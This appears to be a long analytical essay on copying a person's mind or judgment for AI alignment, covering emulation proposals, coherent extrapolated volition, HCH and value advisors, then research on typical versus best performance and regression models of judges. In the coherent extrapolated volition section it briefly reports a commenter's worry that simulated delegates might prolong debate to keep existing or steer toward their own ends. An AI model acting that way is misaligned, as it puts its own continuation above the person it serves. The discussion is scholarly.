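Shulman's other reason for restarting copies bears more directly on alignment. Every copy begins with the motives of the saved state, so an operator can test that state thoroughly, by staging situations or inspecting the software, and then rely on any number of copies. Shulman imagines "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims and would agree to be deleted before experience could change their values. Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* presents joint work with Shulman on whether emulation could help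 people build safe AI, even though it wouldn't be a stable resting point. But Shulman also warns that a government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal person, and replace each copy before it developed doubts.

### What is lost when copies end early

In *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that if ems are just emulations of humans, they may not want a short working life, even with a long retirement. Hanson replied that a culture can press people to find ways to accept what it needs from them. He forecasts that ems will see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

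Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the replica remembers everything up to the last moment, whereas when a spur is deleted after an hour of work, nobody remembers that hour.

Employers can get around the objection by hiring people who don't mind, and Alexander expects those people to volunteer. Someone who wants copies of one particular researcher doesn't have that option. If the researcher would refuse such terms, a copy that accepts them differs from the researcher in a way that could matter in other situations too.

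Hanson concedes that even willing copies lose the chance to learn from their tasks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman, he argues more broadly that innovation suffers if one central em allows only brief copies of itself. Copies that live longer can adapt to different tasks, but there may be no easy way to merge them afterwards, and the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Suppose one copy of the paper reviewer spends a month on statistics and another spends it on proofs. The operator can either discard a month of learning or keep two reviewers who grow less alike. To let a copy learn without changing its values, an operator would also have to separate those values from the rest of the mind, and Hanson doubts that anyone can do this easily.

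Preventing changes in values by ending every copy within hours has another drawback. A researcher may need months of disappointing results to conclude that a line of research won't work. No copy would last long enough to reach that conclusion, and each new one would start out as hopeful as the last. Hanson does expect long-lived minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, but he thinks this would take a few subjective centuries to make an emulation uncompetitive, so it doesn't justify ending copies after an hour.

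A language model trained on one person's writing already works a little like a spur. Every conversation starts from the same saved model, and unless the builder adds memory, earlier conversations don't affect later ones. However, the saved model is trained on years of documents, so it doesn't match the person's state on any particular morning.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a design for finding out people's wishes rather than for getting work done. An AI would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that it may require working out each person's idealized wishes first.

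In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky describes how this might work for one person. The AI observes the person and builds an accurate model of how they make decisions, which amounts to an emulation of the typical self. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, the model predicts that they will drink it. The AI then separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own better-informed ones, and runs the model again. The corrected model predicts that the person would leave the bleach and ask for water. The AI could also give the model more time to think or more self-knowledge.

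Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a computer could at least approximate. A chess program can search for a winning position if it has a definition of one, but telling it to make "good moves" is useless. He admitted that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting coherent wishes from it would not be straightforward. The bleach case is easy because the person's belief is plainly separate from the wish for a drink. Carlsmith objected that people's values and beliefs are often too jumbled to separate this way.

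The 2004 proposal offers some protection against unclear results. Yudkowsky would have the AI track three things: "spread", the range of places the extrapolation might end up; "muddle", the contradictions within a person's wishes; and "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The extrapolated selves also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the case of the reviewer whose verdict depended on the order of two experiences, the AI should detect the spread and hold back from deciding. This is a sensible response to indeterminacy, but someone still has to set how much spread the AI should accept before it holds back.

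Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed their parliament of selves to answer Sobel's objections, but a commenter doubts that the delegates would serve the original person. They might prolong the debate to keep existing, or each might argue for whatever life would make the original person most like that delegate.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry that simulations accurate enough for this purpose might themselves deserve moral consideration. Yudkowsky hopes to avoid this by keeping the model abstract. Hanson and Shulman can't do the same, since their copies have to be complete enough to do a person's job.

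### Indirect normativity

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, telling an AI how to find out what to value instead of giving it a list of values. In 2012 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a more exact version, in which the person being copied does the idealizing.

The builders first record one person's behaviour in enough detail to pick out a mathematical model of that person. They then define an imaginary environment where the modelled person has comfortable surroundings, an enormously powerful computer and unlimited time. The person can study, run experiments and work with copies of themselves, and eventually writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible futures. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever function the person would write. Running the whole simulation would take far too much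 computing power, but the AI only has to reason about the likely result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out.

In this design the person in the simulation, not the builder, chooses between calm reflection and debate and decides when to stop. The copy's initial state matters less than it does for a spur, since a tired person can sleep first, but temperament matters more. A stubborn person could spend a thousand years elaborating their first idea, and a sociable one might go mad.

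Shulman's copies run for only hours so that their values can't drift, but Christiano's simulated person may reflect for longer than any human has lived. The builders could check the simulation against the original's behaviour over the first day or week, but they would have nothing to compare with the utility function the simulated person produces at the end.

### HCH

Christiano later proposed HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", as another way to specify what a person would conclude after careful thought, without anyone having to reflect for long. A copy of the person gets a limited time, such as an hour, to answer a question. During that time it can ask other copies smaller questions, and they have the same time limit and can also consult copies. In principle the chain has no end, so a real system could only approximate it, for example with a model trained to imitate the person's answers.

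If each copy asks ten questions, a tree with three levels below the first copy contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies. Together they do more than a thousand hours of thinking, though no copy works for more than an hour. HCH therefore tries to produce an idealized self's judgment from the work of actual selves. It uses short-lived copies, as Shulman does, but the time limit alone doesn't make them best-day copies. A model trained on the person's answers from ordinary days would imitate the typical self, including the answers given when tired.

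The choice of version matters a lot in such a tree. Suppose the first copy of the reviewer divides a paper into ten yes-or-no questions and needs all ten answers to be right. If the copies are right 90% of the time, as the reviewer might be on a fresh day, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of ten right answers is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. If they are right 68% of the time, the chance is 2%. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer raises these chances to 75% and 6%. Using more copies per question would eventually help in both cases, but copies that start from the same state probably share many mistakes, which would make voting much less helpful.

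Some problems may also be hard to divide. If an assumption on page 3 contradicts a result on page 40, a copy that reads only one of those pages won't notice. Expertise that takes years to acquire is hard to pass on in written answers from people who have had an hour each.

HCH is easier to check than a long reflection, at least piece by piece. A builder can take a few hundred of the smaller questions, give the original person an hour for each, along with the same answers the copy received from copies lower in the tree, and compare the results. A good match would show that the individual copies are accurate, but not that the whole tree reaches the conclusion the original would reach after a thousand hours of thought.

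### An advisor with two models of its user

Another option is to copy two versions and use the difference between them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a personal advisor meant to help people live better by their own standards. The advisor uses questionnaires, interviews and data such as online activity or fitness tracker readings to model both the user's present self and their aspirational self, the person they wish to be. It keeps revising both models for as long as the user consults it. When a user asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host, the advisor compares the two models and gives the answer most likely to bring the user closer to the aspirational self.

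The aspirational self is an idealized self whose improvements the user has chosen. The advisor reports what users would tell themselves if they were more like the people they want to be, and never declares what is right. Users' wishes about how to reach a goal also count. For example, someone who wants to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and exercise doesn't want to lose them in a month by any means necessary.

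Lang's model of the present user could represent the typical self or a more flattering one, depending on the data. A record of purchases and sleep includes the bad weeks. A questionnaire captures how people see themselves, which may already be close to how they would like to be. Lang recommends using both kinds of data, partly because people can be dishonest or mistaken about themselves. If the model of the present user is too flattering, the gap between the two models shrinks and the advisor has little left to suggest.

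### The Anchoring Problem

Lang also sees problems with the aspirational self. It may be incomplete, as when the reviewer wants to be "more careful" but has never considered whether that includes checking every reference. It may be incoherent, as when the reviewer wants to read every proof line by line and also return every paper the same day. And it may change, because people who get closer to an ideal sometimes stop admiring it.

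This last possibility leads to what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values and aspirations the user holds at the moment, but then it indulges every passing excuse. It can instead "drop anchor" by keeping the values and aspirations the user started with, which ties people to ideals they have outgrown.

Suppose the reviewer once told the advisor that they wanted to check every appendix, and on a Friday evening the advisor reminds them. The reviewer answers that they don't want to be that sort of person. Lang gives three possible explanations. The advisor's models may have been wrong, the reviewer's values may really have changed, or the models may be right and the reviewer is disowning an aspiration because it is hard to live up to. An honest reviewer who knows themselves well can distinguish the first two by saying "I never wanted that"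 or "I no longer want that". But people in the third situation say the same things, and may believe them.

Lang connects the third explanation with akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Some conflicts arise only because the person can't do both things, as when the reviewer has time to check the appendices or go to a concert. In others, the person holds two contradictory outlooks. In one, checking the appendices is a duty even if it is boring, and in the other it is pedantry. Lang thinks the advisor needs to suspect akrasia only in the second kind of conflict, and should normally support the outlook the person endorses on reflection. This can't be a strict rule, because Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong, and the outlook he hasn't yet endorsed is the better one.

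### Reasoning with the user

Lang proposes that the advisor and user work out together what has changed, which Lang calls co-reasoning. The advisor asks whether the user ever held the old value, what they felt when they heard the advice, and whether they have met a similar demand before. Both sides have to give reasons. A sudden and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with a clear cause, and if the evidence stays unclear, the advisor leaves its models as they are. The user's feelings can also help, though they are not conclusive. A sense of self-betrayal suggests akrasia, while a sense of distance from the old ideal suggests a real change.

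This seems a reasonable way for a thoughtful person to use such an advisor, but the result depends on the day of the conversation. The reviewer might defend the appendices on Tuesday morning and dismiss them on Friday evening. An advisor could ask again on several days before changing its models. That helps with tiredness, but asking for reasons would still favor people who are good at giving them.

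The advisor also needs a fixed theory of how values change, and Lang argues that users can't be free to replace it. If a user persuaded the advisor to adopt a different theory, the advisor would lose the standard it had used to judge the change legitimate. Every copy therefore keeps part of the builder's philosophy.

Co-reasoning requires the original person to be present. Lang considers this a virtue because some questions about whom to become are for the person to decide rather than for a machine to predict. But the proposals to copy alignment researchers call for emulations that work at great speed without supervision, and such an emulation would have nobody to ask when it faced the Anchoring Problem.

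### Following values as they change

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a similar advisor, iSAGE, that takes a less active part in deciding what its user should become. It would be a language model further trained on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethics, social media posts and transcripts of conversations. When asked for advice, it would describe the kind of person who has made the user's past choices, predict what such a person would do now, and explain how confident it is.

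iSAGE would also act as a "moral mirror" by pointing out where the user's conduct departs from their stated values. In one example, Alex cares about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects that she is visiting them less often and suggests video calls. It also tells her that career and success have risen in priority relative to family and loyalty over the past year, and lets her judge whether she wants that. Lang's advisor would try to work out whether the shift was a lapse or a real change, and then steer her towards her aspirational self.

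Leaving the verdict to Alex doesn't remove the Anchoring Problem, because iSAGE still has to determine what "the kind of person" she is would do. Suppose Alex put family first in 80% of conflicts between family and career in each of nine years, and in 30% of them in the tenth. Her rate is 75% over the whole decade, 55% over the last two years, and 30% over the last year. iSAGE would classify her as a family person or a careerist depending on the period it used, so its designers would have to choose that period or give her a way to choose it.

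Giubilini and colleagues favour a record that changes over time over a fixed set of values because they think people's values partly come from their choices, so there may be no settled values to find before a decision. They suggest that with enough data iSAGE could also forecast how a person's priorities will change, for instance after a major life event. It would then also copy the person's future self, which might not be an improvement on the present one. They call the idea highly speculative, and nobody has yet tested a system like iSAGE for moral guidance.

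Both proposals also risk changing the person they describe. An environmentalist who learns how far they have fallen short might give up on the cause. Lang warns that people tend to trust machines too much, even about their own values, and may come to fit a false description of themselves. If a user grows more like the advisor's model of them, the model may have been accurate or may have influenced them. To tell the difference, a builder could hide a forecast of the user's values from both the user and the advisor for a year, then compare it with what the user values by then.

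## Measurements of people at their usual and at their best

Restarting an emulated worker from a good moment helps only if the worker has such moments and someone can recognize them. Employers have a similar problem, because they see applicants in interviews and on tests, when almost everyone is trying hard, and have to guess how the same people will work on an ordinary day.

In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) trace the distinction to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who divided hiring tests into two kinds. In tests of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, people are asked to do as well as they can. Tests of typical performance are used to investigate "not what the person can do but ...". Cronbach's example was courtesy, which an employer wants from staff even when they aren't on their best behaviour.

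In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to job performance. They defined maximum performance as how well people perform when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance is their average over a long period when they aren't aware of being evaluated and haven't been told to try especially hard. Most real situations fall in between.

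These conditions make people try hard, but a cashier can still take a test of maximum performance while tired or sick with a cold. A single test therefore only approximates a person's best-day self, which also depends on sleep and quiet.

### The supermarket cashiers

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli tested the distinction between usual and best performance on cashiers from 12 supermarket chains, in a study described in *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010). They used two samples, of 635 and 735 cashiers, one made up of new hires and the other of established staff. They measured how quickly and accurately each cashier processed items, both in a job sample test and over four weeks of daily work.

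For speed, the correlation between the test and daily work was 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy, it was 0.11 and 0.17. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the cashiers exactly as their daily work did, and 0 would mean that it was no help in predicting their daily work. If speeds follow a bell curve, then of two cashiers picked at random, the one who was faster on the test is also faster at the till about 54% of the time when the correlation is 0.14, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.32.

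Some cashiers could probably scan quickly but usually saw no reason to. That seems more likely to be the main explanation than noisy measurement, since Xu reports that the measures were highly reliable.

The difference is smaller in some workplaces. Jordan (1990), in *The relationship between typical and maximum performance across levels of job complexity*, studied 69 tele-services representatives using computerized records of their work. They did significantly better in the maximum condition, but their performance showed a moderately high correlation across the three levels of job complexity.

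### How well one version predicts the other

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, combined the available studies and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.42. The correlation varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting. The timing factors they examined made little difference.

If a researcher's best work is one standard deviation above the average of colleagues' best work, it is ahead of about 84% of them. With a correlation of 0.42, our best guess is that this researcher's ordinary work is 0.42 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 66%. There is still roughly a one-in-three chance that the researcher's ordinary work is below average.

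A builder copies only one person, but these comparisons between people still matter because they show how much the gap between best and usual performance varies. If everyone's usual work were exactly 20% worse than their best, the correlation would be 1, and a builder could turn a best-day emulation into a typical one by reducing its performance by 20%. A correlation of 0.42 means that no standard correction will work well, so the builder has to measure the gap in the person being copied.

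Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had compared people's usual and best performance fairly. A fair comparison would measure both in the same way, at about the same time and with good reliability. Field studies usually fail to do this, and short laboratory studies can't measure long-term performance.

Klehe and Latham tried to meet these conditions with 167 students in a Canadian MBA programme. For typical performance, four or five members of each student's study group rated the student's teamwork over a four-month term. The students didn't know during the term that they would be rated. For maximum performance, four or five other classmates rated the same behaviours during a five-day project. This time the students knew about the ratings, and the instructor reminded them that the ratings counted towards their grade.

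The average rating was 3.37 out of 4 for the project and 3.20 for the term, and the two correlated at 0.34. These figures imply that the difference between a student's two ratings had a standard deviation of about half a point, three times the average difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, more than a third of the students were rated lower for the project week, when they were supposed to be at their best, than for the term. Some of this variation must come from disagreement among raters, since different classmates gave the two ratings. But a builder who assumed that the project week showed each student's best would often be wrong.

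### What people can do and what they will do

Klehe and Latham also looked at why the two kinds of performance differ. The students took tests of their knowledge of teamwork and their judgment about how to handle problems with their studies. To measure motivation, the researchers interviewed 79 of them about choices they had made and expected to make.

In the project week, a rise of one standard deviation in ability was associated with a rise of 0.65 standard deviations in the teamwork rating, and motivation added nothing detectable to the prediction. Over the whole term, the associated rise was 0.29 standard deviations for ability and 0.33 for motivation. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports a similar contrast among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, whose general mental ability was related to their maximum performance but not to their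 typical performance.

This suggests that the two emulations need different data. A builder copying the best-day self mainly has to capture what the original knows and how they work. Copying the typical self also requires data on what the original usually makes the effort to do, such as which references the reviewer checks when nobody will ask. Test answers and showpiece essays contain little information about this.

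Klehe and Anderson observed the change in effort directly in *Working Hard and Working Smart*. They had 138 students look up product prices on the websites of two hardware retailers for an hour and a half. The students worked alone on computers with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes, saying only, if asked, that this was to check how the student was doing. Software recorded what the students did throughout.

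| | Alone, before the visit | Watched | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Students worked harder while the experimenter was watching, but their search strategies were no more efficient than before the visit and less efficient than after it.

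Output in the watched minutes correlated at 0.65 with output before the visit and at 0.49 with output after it. Output in the two ordinary periods correlated at 0.73. This shows how well people's ordinary work predicts their own ordinary work, so it is a better benchmark for the first two figures than the cashiers' much lower ones. Tests of digital twins, which are language models given extensive data about one person and asked to answer as that person, use a similar benchmark. Measurement noise lowers all three correlations. The standard correction, using the reliabilities that Klehe and Anderson report, raises them to about 0.90, 0.72 and 1. So the students' ranking was almost identical in the two ordinary periods and somewhat different in the watched minutes.

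The distinction between usual and best performance also appeared here, but it was much smaller than in the supermarkets. This may be because people did one task in one sitting, and a five-minute visit put only mild pressure on them. Over four weeks at a till, people have many more chances to differ in how hard they try.

The gap between typical and maximum performance seems to depend partly on temperament. Xu describes an experiment by Mangos and colleagues on people who start tasks promptly and aren't easily distracted from them. Their maximum performance was about the same as other people's, but when they had to juggle changing priorities, their typical performance stayed closer to their maximum.

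Pressure can also make people perform worse. In a study by Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels, which Xu also describes, people with little confidence in their ability to do an explaining task did worse under maximum conditions than under ordinary ones. Klehe and Anderson's price searchers showed no such pattern, and their confidence was, if anything, less closely related to output when someone was watching. Explaining something badly to an evaluator is probably more embarrassing than doing badly at looking up a printer's price. An emulation trained on an anxious person's examinations may copy their anxiety as well as their ability.

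### Lucky days

Some researchers take the highest value from someone's ordinary work as that person's maximum instead of arranging a test. Klehe and Latham list this among the weaknesses of earlier studies. A builder could easily make the same mistake by searching a researcher's records for the most impressive day.

Suppose the reviewer of safety papers has no good or bad days, and always has a 70% chance of finding each of the 30 errors in a day's paper. Luck alone then gives the daily scores a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 70%. On average, the highest of ten scores drawn from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reviewer should score about 82% on the best of ten days. If the builder tests the reviewer again, the expected score is still 70%.

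A longer record makes the mistake worse. For this reviewer, the highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 90%. The reviewer in the original example, who had three kinds of day, averaged the same score when fresh, so someone who looked only at the top score couldn't tell the two reviewers apart.

Sackett's later definition of maximum performance rules out exceptionally good days, because it requires a level that the person can produce on demand. In Sackett's example, a basketball player makes 7 of 10 free throws when concentrating. If the player once makes all 10, the maximum is still about 7.

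The builder can separate ability from luck by having the reviewer read two papers a day and scoring each one. The papers are assigned at random so that the easy ones don't tend to fall on the same days. The builder picks the best day using only the first paper's score, then looks at the second paper's score. If the reviewer has no good or bad days, the second score will average 70%. If the record includes days when the reviewer really was fresh, it will usually be close to 90%.

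The same data show how much of the variation in scores comes from the day. For the reviewer who is always the same, scores on two papers read on the same day are uncorrelated. For the reviewer who finds 50%, 70% or 90% of errors depending on the day, and averages 68%, the real differences between days have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is a variance of 196. Luck adds a variance of about 8², or 64, so the correlation between the two scores is 196 / (196 + 64), or about 0.75. Ten days would usually be enough to distinguish this correlation from zero, but not to measure it precisely.

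The builder can also use the correlation to judge how far to trust a single high score. If this reviewer scores 90% on one paper, 22 points above the average, about three quarters of the difference is likely to be real. The best estimate of the reviewer's level that day is 68 + 0.75 × 22, or about 85%. For the reviewer who never varies, the best estimate stays at 70% however high the score. A statistical model that removes a judge's inconsistency would discard real improvements on good days as well as lucky scores.

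Few people's existing records contain two comparable tasks a day, but the builder can instead average the scores from rested, undisturbed days. Over 16 such days, luck shifts the average by only about 2 points. If that average is 71%, either the reviewer has no 90% self to copy or sleep and quiet don't bring it out.

These measurements require a score, which conceptual research seldom provides. Asking the reviewer the same question on different days could show that their conclusions differ, but not which conclusion came from the better day.

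### Tiredness and mood

Klehe and Anderson chose a tedious task partly so that people would tire of it quickly. Eight of their 150 volunteers quit and forfeited their reward, complaining that the work was too boring or too strenuous. Among those who stayed, time on the task fell by about half a standard deviation between the first unobserved period and the second, and clicks per minute by about 0.4 standard deviations. The decline would probably have been larger if the people who minded the task most had not already left.

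The students' effort fell, but they found slightly more prices per minute in the second period than in the first, a difference that could have been due to chance. At Hanson's rate of 0.1% per minute, output should have dropped by 4 or 5% over 45 minutes. The students may have learned enough about the websites to make up for the drop in effort. An operator who replaced each worker with a fresh copy every 45 minutes would have lost that learning.

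The students were also probably not tired in the way that matters for Hanson's surgeon. After 45 minutes of dull work, a visit from the experimenter raised their output by a third, so they could evidently still do the task well and had mostly stopped wanting to. For work like this, a builder who wants best-day performance may need a motivated copy more than a rested one. This may not hold for a surgeon at the end of a night shift, who can be fully motivated and still make mistakes.

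Xu studied mood by giving questionnaires to 48 sushi chefs in Canada and observing them at work under typical and maximum conditions. The gap between a chef's usual and best work was related to job tenure, self-regulation (roughly, how well the chef keeps their own behaviour on course) and negative trait affect (a lasting tendency towards unpleasant feelings). Conscientiousness, emotional stability and the other measures of feeling, including current mood, had no significant effect.

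Xu's sample of 48 people is too small to show that lasting temperament matters and passing mood doesn't. If that were true, a builder could set a chef's usual level once and ignore how the chef felt on any given morning. With 48 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect of mood. Xu also tested several possible influences at once, which makes it more likely that one of them looked important by chance. The study of Toronto students, which tested them daily, was better able to detect day-to-day changes, and it found that they got more done on sharper days.

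A builder can't infer from group data how mood affects one particular researcher. The researcher would have to record their mood and complete a scored task every day. The builder would need about 85 days of records to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between mood and score, and nearly 200 days for a correlation of 0.2.

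## Statistical models of one person that remove or reproduce errors

A builder without months of daily records can still make a rough copy of someone's judgment from a few hundred past decisions. The oldest method, judgmental bootstrapping, dates from the early 1960s. Researchers fit a regression to one person's past judgments, then use the formula in place of that person to judge new cases. The formula always produces the same judgment for identical cases, so it copies something close to the averaged self.

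The method doesn't require anyone to know which past judgments were right. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist notes a few facts, or cues, such as earlier attempts and whether the caller has a weapon, but seldom learns what happened afterwards. The regression weights the cues so that their sum comes as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings, so everything the formula contains about suicide comes from the psychologist.

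A regression model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg's explanation is that the clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead people to judge the same case differently on different occasions. If these differences are random, they can only make the judgments less accurate, and a regression over many cases averages them out.

### The lens model equation

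Psychologists analyse such judgments with an equation based on Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which relates both the judgment and the true outcome to the same cues. It has five terms:

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them. Researchers call it the judge's consistency.
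- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and judgments that the weighted sums miss. It is above zero if the judge makes good use of combinations of cues, or of information that isn't among the cues.

The equation is:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

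The equation comes from splitting the judgments into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder, and splitting the outcomes the same way. In a regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues. The judgments and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their weighted sums or through their remainders, and these are the equation's two terms.

The model of the judge consists of the judge's weighted sum without the remainder. Its consistency is 1, so the second term disappears and its accuracy is G × Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the model's advantage:

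G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The model is more accurate than the person when the person loses more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain from whatever the weighted sum misses. If C is zero and the person has any skill in weighting the cues, the model is more accurate unless the person is perfectly consistent.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rₛ. A judge's Rₛ can fall below 1 because they change their mind from day to day, or because they reliably use a pattern that no weighted sum can express, such as treating a high score as alarming only when another score is low. The regression discards both the day-to-day changes and the pattern. A true averaged self would keep the pattern, so the regression is a simplified version of that self.

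### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the method on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each patient had already been diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed the important signs lay in combinations of scores, so a weighted sum should have been a poor substitute for their judgment.

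The typical judge's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical judge's model at 0.31. The table applies the equation to the figures for all 861 patients, both for the typical judge and for a composite judge Goldberg made by averaging all 29 ratings of each patient.

| | Typical judge | Average of all 29 judges |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
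| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Model's accuracy (G × Rₑ) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Lost through inconsistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Gained from what the weighted sum misses | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Model's advantage | +0.027 | −0.016 |
| Judge's measured accuracy | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The model of the composite judge was no more accurate than the composite judge itself (0.33 against 0.35), because averaging 29 people had already cancelled most of their individual inconsistency, leaving only half as much accuracy to recover. Averaging also kept whatever useful patterns the clinicians shared, which the regression then discarded.

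A builder could expect something similar from averaging one person's answers over many days. If a clinician rated every patient on 29 different days, the average of those ratings would be an actual averaged self, and replacing it with a regression might give worse results. However, hardly anyone would rate 861 patients 29 times, and the regression can stand in for that average with only one rating of each patient.

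Goldberg also tested the models on new patients. A model built from half the patients and tested on the other half was more accurate than the clinician in 86% of comparisons. A model built from only a tenth of the patients was still more accurate in 72%.

These gains are reliable but small. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to the actual diagnoses, reached 0.46. The typical clinician fell 0.18 short of that, and modelling recovered 0.03, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining gap came from clinicians giving the scores the wrong weights, which the model copies. The least accurate clinician scored 0.14, and that clinician's model scored 0.16. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser had already warned, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions.

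Such a model can beat the person's best day if bad days only make the person less consistent. Suppose a clinician's consistency is 0.9 when fresh and 0.6 when tired. If G × Rₑ is 0.31 and C is zero, the clinician's accuracy is 0.28 when fresh and 0.19 when tired, and the model's is 0.31. But a tired clinician might instead ignore half of the scores. The regression would then blend the careful weights with the careless ones, and the model could do worse than the clinician does when fresh. Goldberg's analysis doesn't separate fresh days from tired ones.

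### Other judges and other tasks

The advantage of models over judges extends well beyond clinicians. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, judges scored 0.55 and their models 0.64.

One of Karelaia and Hogarth's comparisons suggests that models may do less well when judges have to find or assess the cues themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those cases, compared with 0.03 when researchers gave the judges a list of cues, probably because the judges used information that the researchers hadn't recorded. The reviewer of safety papers also has to find the cues, since a paper doesn't come with 11 scores. A regression on the paper's length, topic and number of experiments would miss much of what the reviewer notices.

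Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. They left out studies in which judges received feedback, since people seldom get any in practice. The models' average advantage in accuracy over the judges was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). By their count, the models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks.

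The exceptions don't follow an obvious rule. Clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17 in one study, but lost by 0.05 in another of much the same task. In four weather forecasting tasks, forecasters and their models tied. The average advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the experts' confidence interval included zero.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also estimated the advantage after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, using the 31 studies that allowed it. This raised the overall figure to 0.23 and made the advantage slightly larger for experts than for novices, so whether experts gain less remains unclear. They consider the corrected figure more accurate, but the uncorrected 0.07 is probably the better guide to what modelling will achieve in practice, because a builder has to work with imperfect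 measurements.

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a larger scale in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. They asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half of them could look at figures for an American city of their choice. For each person and city, the researchers replaced the 12 estimates with a smooth curve fitted to them.

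Estimates were off by an average of 16.1°F for people without help and 12.7°F for people with help. The curves reduced these errors by 0.75°F and 0.63°F respectively. They helped most for cities in the southern hemisphere and had no clear benefit for American ones. Smoothing can't correct a misconception, though. If someone forgets that July is winter in Sydney, the curve will still show summer in the middle of the year.

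### Equal and random weights

Hardy and colleagues also tried replacing each estimate with the average of the same person's estimates for the months before and after. This worked about as well as the fitted curve. The improvement therefore required only the fact that neighbouring months have similar weather, not a detailed model of how anyone thought about temperatures.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had raised a broader version of this objection in 1974. They argued that formulas with equal or even random weights also do well against human judges, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel later reached a similar conclusion by comparing random weights with expert judgments. If almost any sensible weights do well, a model's success doesn't show that it has captured the judge's policy.

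In Goldberg's data, a formula that adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others, all with equal weight, correlated with the diagnoses at 0.44. None of the models of the 29 clinicians did better than 0.43. Someone had to know which scores to add and which to subtract, but the formula uses no information about how any of the clinicians weighed them.

Equal weights do well because weighted sums of related cues tend to agree. Suppose one reviewer counts a paper's rigour twice as much as its originality, and another does the reverse. If rigour and originality vary equally and correlate at 0.5, the two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.93 with each other and at 0.98 with an equally weighted sum. A builder who copied the wrong reviewer would therefore see little difference in the scores.

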